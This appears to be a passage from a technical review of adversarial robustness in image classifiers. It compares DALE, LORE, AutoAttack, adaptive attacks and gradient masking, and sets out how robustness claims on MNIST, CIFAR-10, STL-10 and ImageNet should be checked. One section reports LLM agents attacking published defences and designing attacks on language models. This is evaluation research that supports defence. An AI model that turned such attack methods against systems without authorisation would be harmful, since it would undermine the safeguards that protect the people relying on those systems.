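Robey and colleagues tested with FGSM and PGD only. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, DALE scored 99.1% on clean digits and 94.5% under 10-step PGD, compared with 98.1% and 93.1% for PGD training and 98.9% and 94.0% for TRADES. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 include runs of DALE with ν held fixed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
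| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| DALE, learned ν, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, learned ν, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, learned ν, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

Robey and colleagues attribute the strong results to learning ν during training, but the table supports this only weakly. A fixed ν of 0.1 gives higher clean and robust accuracy than the learned multiplier with ρ = 0.5. Compared with the learned multiplier at ρ = 0.8, its robust accuracy is within 0.6 points and its clean accuracy is 1.4 points higher. The learned multiplier has clearly higher robust accuracy only at ρ = 1.1, where its clean accuracy is lower. Fixed values below 0.1 would probably give a similar balance, but the comparison does not include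 any. A separate sweep in the same paper also gives 83.8% clean accuracy for ρ = 0.8, so differences of about a point may be noise.

Most of DALE's advantage over TRADES must come from something other than the multiplier. On CIFAR-10, DALE uses a KL divergence as its robust loss and cross-entropy as its clean loss, which makes its objective close to that of TRADES with ν in place of 1/β, so a β of 6 corresponds to ν = 0.17. Yet DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 or 0.2 has about six points more clean accuracy than the TRADES baseline, at almost the same robust accuracy. Differences in training settings or code are a more likely cause. The comparison also needs AutoAttack results, since MART's lead under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack in later tests.

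The limit ρ controls the trade-off. With ResNet-18, raising ρ from 0.1 to 1.1 lowered clean accuracy from 93.0% to 82.1% and raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 51.7%. But with ResNet-50, robust accuracy peaked at 52.0% at ρ = 0.6 and fell to 49.9% at ρ = 1.1. Loosening the limit cannot worsen the best possible robust loss, so the decline must come from imperfect optimization, overfitting or the difference between loss and accuracy.

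### When the duality gap is small

The loop solves the dual problem, whose best value can be lower than that of the original problem by an amount called the duality gap. Suppose only two networks are available. A has a clean loss of 0.2 and a robust loss of 2.0, and B has 1.0 for both. Only A meets a clean-loss limit of 0.6, so the best robust loss is 2.0. The dual value peaks at ν = 1.25, where both networks give a total of 1.5, so the gap is 0.5. The loop picks B when ν is below 1.25 and A when it is above, so it may keep switching between them.

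A third network whose outputs are the average of A's and B's would close the gap. If the loss is convex in the outputs, this network has a clean loss of at most 0.6 and a robust loss of at most 1.5. Robey and colleagues therefore assume that:

- for any blend of two networks' outputs, some network of the same design comes within α of it on every image;
- some network meets the clean-loss limit with room to spare;
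- the average clean and robust losses on the training set are close to their true averages, within ζ, for every choice of weights.

The paper bounds the gap by Mα + (1 + ν)ζ, where M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the outputs. By the paper's own definitions, the first term should be (1 + ν)Mα, because the proof tightens the clean-loss limit by Mα and the bound omits the resulting νMα term.

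A large network may well satisfy the first assumption, but M can be too large because cross-entropy becomes steeper without limit as the probability of the correct class falls. Even if no probability falls below 0.01, M is 100, so an α of 0.01 allows a gap of 1, more than the clean-loss limit of 0.8. The third assumption conflicts with robust overfitting, in which training and test results diverge.

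The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights for each value of the Lagrange multiplier and the true worst perturbation for each image, but neither is guaranteed. It shows only that some set of optimal weights roughly meets the limit, and training may find a different set.

### A separate price for each image

*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned multiplier to visual encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use. CLIP's image encoder, for instance, gives photographs embeddings close to those of matching text descriptions, so it can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on.

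LORE fine-tunes a published encoder without labels. It minimizes the distance between the new embedding of the attacked image and the original embedding of the clean one. It also limits how far the clean embedding may move:

squared distance from the original embedding ≤ ρ × squared length of the original embedding.

This limit applies to each image separately, so every image needs its own multiplier. A small two-layer network calculates each multiplier from the original embedding. For each batch, the program runs PGD, updates the encoder five times on the resulting images, and then updates the multiplier network once.

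Khodabandeh and colleagues compare LORE with FARE, which uses the same robust loss without the limit. They trained both on ImageNet at 4/255, starting from a CLIP encoder, and tested them at the same budget with two versions of AutoPGD from AutoAttack:

| Test images | Original CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, attacked | LORE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 10.7% | 17.8% |
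| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 55.9% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 27.4% |
| STL-10 | 97.2% | 85.6% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 56.1% |
| Average of 13 datasets other than ImageNet | 64.0% | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |

The original encoder's accuracy under attack was close to zero. LORE improves on FARE in both respects, but part of its lead may come from the repeated encoder updates. Both methods trained for the same number of epochs, so FARE would have made a fifth as many updates if it updated once per batch. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that LORE did better with three or five updates than with one. They also report that LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less time than FARE, which suggests that the extra updates do not fully explain its lead. With a small DINOv2 encoder, LORE mainly improved clean accuracy, from 69.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy at 4/255 hardly changed.

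Adding the clean distance to FARE's loss with a fixed weight gave a worse trade-off over a range of weights than LORE did over a range of limits. In another test, a single learned multiplier for all images gave similar clean accuracy to the multiplier network but much lower robust accuracy. A single multiplier can enforce the limit only on average, so some images may exceed it as long as others stay well below. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a multiplier network with too little capacity has a similar problem, enforcing averages over groups of constraints.

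The theory behind LORE is weaker than its experiments. Khodabandeh and colleagues prove that moving an embedding within the limit changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the value they used most often, this bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, too loose to guarantee that the label stays the same. In their proof of a small duality gap, they also conclude that the multipliers are zero for almost every image, which would mean that the limit has no effect. They mistakenly assume that the solution lies strictly inside the limit, when it may lie exactly on it.

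### Learning the price or fixing it

Learning the multiplier brings its own tuning problems. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training agents under safety limits, notes that primal-dual loops can be slow and sensitive to the relative step sizes of the two updates. The usual multiplier update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier can overshoot because it keeps rising until the loss falls below the limit, and then takes time to come down. One remedy is to make the multiplier also respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing. Another is the augmented Lagrangian, which steadies the loop by adding a penalty on the squared violation.

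In the 2021 experiments with DALE, the multiplier likewise rose until the clean loss met its limit and then declined, which shifted training towards robustness. Robey and colleagues trained for 200 epochs so that the multiplier could settle before the first cut in the learning rate. An epoch took about as long as with TRADES, and almost 50% longer than with PGD training. The method removes one setting but adds others, since they also had to tune the multiplier's step size and the amount of noise. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents DALE again and then a different formulation, in which the attacker and the trainer optimize different losses.

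A limit on the clean loss is easier to interpret than a fixed weight. A limit of 0.8 sets the highest acceptable average loss, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.1 depends on the network, the data and the scale of the losses, so the trainer cannot tell from the weight what the clean loss will be. The limit still does not specify an accuracy. A cross-entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the correct class, and DALE's networks with that limit labelled about 85% of clean images correctly.

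A learned multiplier is therefore most useful when an application requires a certain level of clean performance, or when different images need different multipliers, as in LORE. For a single trade-off on CIFAR-10, a short sweep of fixed weights is simpler and, based on the published evidence, about as good. In either case, the trainer should check the clean loss on held-out images, because DALE adjusts its multiplier using the training images, and a large network can meet the loss limit on those images but exceed it on new ones.

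## Testing the trained classifier

Adv-BNN lost most of its lead when Zimmermann averaged the gradients, and MeanSparse lost its record to an attack built for it. A test that would have caught both errors before publication has six steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Run AutoAttack on the test set.
3. Write an attack for this particular defence.
4. Check that the attacks behave as working attacks should.
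5. Repeat the test at other budgets and in other norms.
6. Report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, with the spread over several training runs.

The tester sets the threat model first, because a tester who had already seen the results could choose a perturbation budget that makes the classifier look more robust. The usual L-infinity budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the defence, including any processing of the image before it reaches the network.

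### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many overstated results on badly chosen attack settings, especially PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. AutoAttack leaves the tester no settings to choose. It runs four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps to raise the cross-entropy.
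- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that reaches each of those nine classes.
- **Square** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, not its gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

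Under an L-infinity budget, APGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. It checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of the 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point it has found. This lets the search cover a wide area early and refine the best result later.

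The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. If the correct class leads by 200 in the raw scores, or logits, the probabilities of the other classes are around 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, and the gradient vanishes. A network can reach such gaps just by multiplying all its logits by a large number, which changes no label. For an attack without a target class, the loss is

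DLR = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Like the ratios that could defeat random logit scaling, it does not change if the network multiplies all its logits by the same number.

The results for five CIFAR-10 defences, at 8/255 or 0.031, show why one attack is not enough. All figures are robust accuracies:

| Defence | Claimed | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
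|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| New loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly affects the network with the new loss, but the DLR attack defeats it completely. FAB fails on every image that k-Winners-Take-All classifies correctly, while Square fools the classifier on most of them. The 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack still overestimates this defence's robustness. When Croce and Hein ran Square with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%.

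### The retest of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining classifier, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. Its published figure came from a form of PGD with 180 restarts and 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

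Networks trained with plain PGD, TRADES or "free" training lost about three to five points of accuracy. Other variants of adversarial training did much worse. Of two networks trained with bilateral adversarial training, one fell from 58.6% to 29.4% and the other from 66.9% to 26.9%, both well below PGD training's 44.0%. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized classifiers, averaging gradients over 20 noise draws. Accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine, and more than 10 points lower in seven. The sample leaves out defences whose authors supplied neither a model nor code.

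RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimization loop at prediction time, because the standard attacks are unreliable on classifiers without these properties. Scores from a shortened AutoAttack are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. When testing the distance-based last layer, Wang left out the FAB attack and cut the steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points above RobustBench's, and some papers claim improvements no larger than that.

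Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and stronger attacks now exist. *Auto-ART* cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and *SDM* (2026) introduces a white-box attack that has higher success rates than earlier methods and uses a similar amount of computation.

### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack treats every network alike, so it can miss a weakness that is specific to one defence. The usual reason is gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and a remedy for each:

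- Some defences contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. The attacker uses BPDA, as in the attack on MeanSparse. If the operation barely changes the image, the attacker can simply skip it in the backward pass.
- Noise makes gradients random, and the attacker averages them over many draws.
- A long loop, such as one that cleans the image repeatedly before classification, can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker writes the image as a function of other variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, and searches over those variables. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

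Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Under their attacks, six of these, tested without any adversarial training that the original papers had added, fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh fell to 55%. PGD training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

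Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which target the defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Robustness claims were still unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. For most of the 13, accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline model.

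Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. They read each paper and its code, guessed which component of the defence mattered, wrote a loss aimed at it, and revised the loss after each failed attempt. Their final attacks were all simpler than those in the original papers, which often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

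A good attack loss must be easy to optimize, and raising it must bring the attack closer to success. The average cross-entropy in Dbouk and Shanbhag's example does not meet the second requirement. To attack defences that try to detect adversarial examples, Tramèr and colleagues often used a loss that makes the network's internal features match those of a real image from another class.

A weak attack is also harmful when a defence uses it for adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training in this way were less robust than adversarial training alone. One example is ME-Net, which reconstructs each image before classifying it. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training was 52.8%, but Croce and Hein measured 26.3%.

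### Automated testing

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents built on language models. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences but 37% of real ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%.

The 24 exercises are clean, simple implementations from a self-study course. The 51 real defences are implementations of published research, many with messy code and outdated libraries. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. They suggest counting a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

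Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a differentiable version of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1. Much of the gap between the agents' results on exercises and on real defences thus came from software difficulties, though agents also failed to repair masked gradients.

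A general attack such as Square can break many defences without any adaptation, so the 37% does not directly measure skill at adaptive attacks. The threshold also counts some partly robust networks as broken. For example, the "free"-trained CIFAR-10 network scores 41.5% under AutoAttack, just below half of its 86.1% clean accuracy.

These results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. The project's published attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In tests on language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that human experts routinely beat automated attacks. A few months later, agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. This work does not test whether agents have improved as much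 at attacking image classifiers, but it would be unwise to treat the 37% figure as a limit.

Having an agent attack the classifier is already a sensible extra test. In the earlier version of AutoAdvExBench, running the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack disproves the claim of robustness, but a failed one may only mean that the agent could not run the code.

Automated tools can also screen networks before a full test. Auto-ART scores a network by how well its features separate the classes, which is about 30 times faster than running attacks. Its rankings have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two put about nine in ten pairs of networks in the same order. That is accurate enough for choosing which networks to test first, but not for reporting robustness.

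### Sanity checks and their limits

Rakin and colleagues checked their noisy networks for five signs of gradient masking, all of which contradict how a working attack should behave. One-step attacks should not beat multi-step ones, because extra steps should only help. Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Accuracy should reach zero when the size of the perturbation is unlimited, because the attacker could then replace an image of a cat with an image of a dog.

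The black-box attack Square beats white-box attacks on two defences in the AutoAttack table, which is a sign of gradient masking. It beats every white-box attack on k-Winners-Take-All, and it beats APGD-CE by 54 points on the network with the new loss.

A network that shows a warning sign can still have some robustness. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while the best white-box attack reduced it only to 90.6%. The thresholds in the network's first layer probably flatten some gradients. The network is robust on most digits, but a tester who used only gradient attacks would overstate its accuracy under attack by about two percentage points.

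Passing the checks is even weaker evidence, because they mainly detect gradients that fail badly and can miss partial masking. Parametric Noise Injection showed none of the five signs in its original CIFAR-10 tests. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* tested it with a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. Plain adversarial training scored 50.9% under ten-step PGD, and adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network scored 44.5%. Under gradient averaging, all ten noisy ResNet-50 networks in the study scored below their noise-free baselines. Clean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.0% in the 4/255 example, so the noise seems to have traded some robustness for clean accuracy.

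The A3 module, which rescales activations, is a more recent case. Gonçalves and colleagues point out that accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger and that Square is the weakest attack in AutoAttack against their network, as expected. But the module's gain under AutoAttack was less than a third of its gain under PGD, and this comparison is more informative than those checks.

### Other norms and budgets

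A network trained against one norm can be vulnerable in another. Besides L-infinity and L2, testers often use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the label is

- margin / (sum of the absolute weights) in the L-infinity norm;
- margin / (length of the weight vector) in the L2 norm;
- margin / (largest absolute weight) in the L1 norm.

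Suppose two classifiers for CIFAR-10-sized images both have a margin of 0.4. One relies on a single input with weight 1, and the other gives all 3,072 inputs a weight of 0.01. The changes needed to fool them are:

| Classifier | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, weight 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3,072 inputs, weight 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.72 | 40 |
| Attacker's budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 4 |

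The first classifier withstands the L-infinity attack but fails against the other two, and the second does the opposite. L-infinity training tends to produce classifiers like the first because it removes weight from weak features, as Tsipras and colleagues found on MNIST.

Deep networks are less extreme, but the same geometry limits what a result in one norm guarantees about another. A network that classifies correctly under every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of RobustBench's L2 budget for CIFAR-10. Robustness to larger L2 changes has to be tested separately.

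In Auto-ART's tests of leading CIFAR-10 models across several norms, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below average robustness. Auto-ART also cites a benchmark with 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, where worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Some gap is inevitable because the worst result can't be better than the average. An attacker can choose the norm, so an image should count as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under the attacks in every norm that the threat model includes.

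L1 attacks can succeed without changing a few pixels drastically. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L1 budget of 4 and succeeded on 96.0% of the images it had classified correctly. When they allowed no pixel value to change by more than 16/255, the attack still succeeded on 92.7%. Under that limit, the attacker can use the whole budget on 64 of the 3,072 values, about 2% of the image. The limit's effect on the attack varied more among adversarially trained networks.

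Testing at several budgets within one norm is also useful. A plot of accuracy against budget, from zero to well beyond the training budget, shows whether robustness fades gradually or ends just past 8/255. The largest budgets on the plot provide the unlimited-budget check.

### Judging a paper

Robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy, because a defence can improve one by lowering the other. It should also be reported for several training runs. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, results from FGSM training with a random start varied by more than five points between runs, which would hide most of the improvements that papers claim. There is also a separate sampling error, which depends on the size of the test set. A noisy classifier's predictions also vary when it is run repeatedly on the same attacked images, and Croce and Hein report the mean and standard deviation over five repetitions.

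Incomplete tests still appear. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) describes AutoAttack and the retest of 49 defences but evaluates its own method with only FGSM, PGD and C&W. Its best MNIST network keeps 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, where nearly all the unconstrained networks fail. PGD training had reached 93.2% in 2017 at the larger budget of 0.3. Khan and colleagues rightly call their robustness empirical and not certified, because they limit the network's sensitivity only at sampled points.

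A reader can check most claims of robustness with these questions:

1. Does the paper state the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows?
2. Does it report the full AutoAttack, and is the gain there about as large as under PGD?
3. Did the authors attack the new component directly, and do they describe the attempts that failed?
4. If the classifier is random, did they average gradients over more and more draws until accuracy stopped falling?
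5. Does accuracy reach zero as the budget grows?
6. Is the baseline a well-tuned, adversarially trained network with the same architecture and data?
7. Does the paper give clean accuracy and the spread over several training runs?
8. Does it claim robustness only in the norms it tested?
9. Are the code and weights public, so that other people can attack the network?

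## What results on MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet show

Even a careful test measures robustness on only one set of images. MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet differ in ways that change the score:

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8/255 |
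| STL-10 | 96 × 96, colour | 10 | 5,000 labelled | 8,000 | none agreed |
| ImageNet | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | 50,000 | 4/255 |

### MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink). An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, or lower an ink pixel from 1 to at least 0.7. A network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image removes both changes. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of strokes, can cross 0.5 and round to the other value.

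The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned a similar method through adversarial training alone. Its few working first-layer filters compute max(0, αx − β) for a pixel value x. When α = 1, an attacker with budget ε cannot change a filter's output for any pixel whose value is below β − ε.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested how far this kind of robustness extends. They attacked several networks in three norms: L-infinity, L2 and L0, which counts the pixels that the attacker changes. They ran many attacks, with and without gradients, and kept the most successful one for each image:

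| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding pixel values without adversarial training gives 64% accuracy at the usual perturbation limit. The thresholds that Mądry and colleagues set by hand had failed on every image, probably because they removed changes only to dark pixels, while rounding also removes changes to bright ones.

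Thresholds help much less in the other norms, where an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Pushing a background pixel past 0.5 takes a change of 0.5, so an L2 budget of 1.5 is enough for nine pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.3 would take more than five times that budget but push no background pixel past 0.5. When the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, the adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one.

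The L2 result also depends heavily on the attack. At a budget of 1.5, the adversarially trained network kept 88% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack but only 37% under the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The network therefore masks its gradients under L2 changes, although it is robust in another norm. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at an L2 budget of 4.5, but they tested with PGD, which uses gradients.

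Schott and colleagues' own method, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), trains a separate generative network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network best reproduces the image. To classify one image, it tries 8,000 starting points for each digit and refines the best with 50 gradient steps. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS's scores may be too high because an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through this search. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of clean images correctly.

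Even in the L-infinity norm, the ranking depends on the exact perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network is more robust at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues found that ABS with rounded pixels would be much more robust at 0.35. An attacker needs changes of 0.34 to fool the adversarially trained network on half the images, compared with 0.44 for ABS with rounded pixels.

Success on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3 is weak evidence for a method, because the network may have learned little more than to threshold pixel values. Failure is more informative, since perturbations are harder to remove on most other image datasets. MNIST also remains useful for exact checks, because networks trained on it can be small enough for a program to compute their true robust accuracy.

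### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 pixels spread over the whole range of brightness, so no simple threshold removes the attack. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, measured how much this matters by pushing pixel values towards 0 and 1. For a saturation level p, they replaced each pixel x with

½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged. At level 16, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.09. People can still recognize the objects, and ordinary training reaches almost the same clean accuracy as before.

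They then trained and tested networks on each version with PGD at 8/255. From level 2 to level 16, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. At level 1, which reduces contrast, robust accuracy was 33.0%. Brightening or darkening the images also changed robust accuracy considerably. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore depends on the contrast and brightness of the images as well as the training method.

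Neither the limited pixel range nor the distance between classes fully explains why networks resist attacks better on more saturated images. Saturated pixels lie near the ends of the allowed range, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack leave that range made little difference. Saturation also moves the classes further apart, but a gap remained when Ding and colleagues rescaled several versions of MNIST to have the same distance between classes. Under attack, the networks kept their original prediction on 91.3% of images for a smoothed version and 98.6% for a black-and-white one.

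Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images also has a ceiling below 100%. A small study by Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people label only about 90% of these images correctly. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 test images that the team's record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 scored 44%.

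Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images. The study assumes that people would get all of them right, which gives

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the people's estimated accuracy to 96.5%.

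The people would probably have made roughly a third of their errors without any attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The network had mislabelled about 630 of the 2,629 images before the attack, so the sample contains many hard images.

The attack targeted the network rather than the people, so the 90% also doesn't measure human robustness. The ceiling may move as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. A test with three people and one network can show that the ceiling exists but can't locate it precisely. If a paper claims much more than 90% at 8/255, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a better classifier.

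### STL-10 and sampling error

STL-10 has only 500 labelled training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so a network trained adversarially on them is likely to overfit. The dataset also includes 100,000 unlabelled images, but plain adversarial training cannot use them. Each image has 27,648 input values, nine times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so each attack step on the same convolutional network takes about nine times as much computation.

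Few groups report robustness on STL-10, partly for these reasons and partly because RobustBench has no table for it. Researchers who want a baseline must train one themselves, and they have less reason to tune it than their own method. In the Adv-BNN experiments, Liu and colleagues used a smaller network for STL-10 than for their other datasets. The method's reported lead on STL-10 disappeared when Zimmermann tuned the baseline and averaged the attack's gradients.

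A comparison with newer networks also suggests that the early baselines were weak. In the Adv-BNN experiments on STL-10, adversarial training scored 46.7% and Adv-BNN scored 51.8% at a budget of 0.015, just under 4/255. The CLIP encoder that Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned with LORE scored 56.1% at 4/255 under a stronger attack, without training on the dataset's labels. Its clean accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 63.2% for the adversarially trained network.

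The size of the test set limits how small a difference a test can detect. If a network classifies a share a of n test images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n].

At 30% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±1.0 point on STL-10's 8,000 test images and ±2.8 points on 1,000 images. The 0.3-point gap between Adv-BNN and its tuned baseline is therefore far too small to rank them, though sampling error cannot explain the original 10-point lead.

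When two networks face the same test images, only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 800 of 8,000 images, the margin for the difference in accuracy is about

1.96 × √800 / 8,000 ≈ 0.7 points.

If two classifiers disagree on 3,200 test images, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracies is 1.4 points. Most papers give only the two accuracies, so readers cannot calculate this margin. It also doesn't cover the variation between training runs.

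Researchers now often use STL-10 to test networks trained on other datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes it among 13 "unseen" datasets for networks that classify images by comparing them with text, and measures robust accuracy on 1,000 images from each. However, STL-10's creators took its labelled images from ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen similar images and perhaps some of the same ones. A good STL-10 score is therefore weak evidence that such a network's robustness extends to unfamiliar images.

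### ImageNet, its subsets and its samples

"ImageNet" in a paper's title or abstract can refer to quite different tests. The full task has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training photographs per class. The ImageNet-143 subset from the Adv-BNN experiments has about 126 small training images per class and 7,105 test images. Imagenette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

*S2O* (2026), which adds a term based on weight statistics to adversarial training, improved robust accuracy on Imagenette by 2.2 and 3.4 points for two vision transformers. Both had already been trained on the full ImageNet, including Imagenette's ten classes, before adversarial training began. The gains may be real, but they do not predict the gain on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where an attacker can often push an image into a very similar category.

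Other papers use all 1,000 classes but test on a sample of the images to save computation. RobustBench uses 5,000 of the 50,000 test images, which gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 60% accuracy, compared with about 3.0 for 1,000 images.

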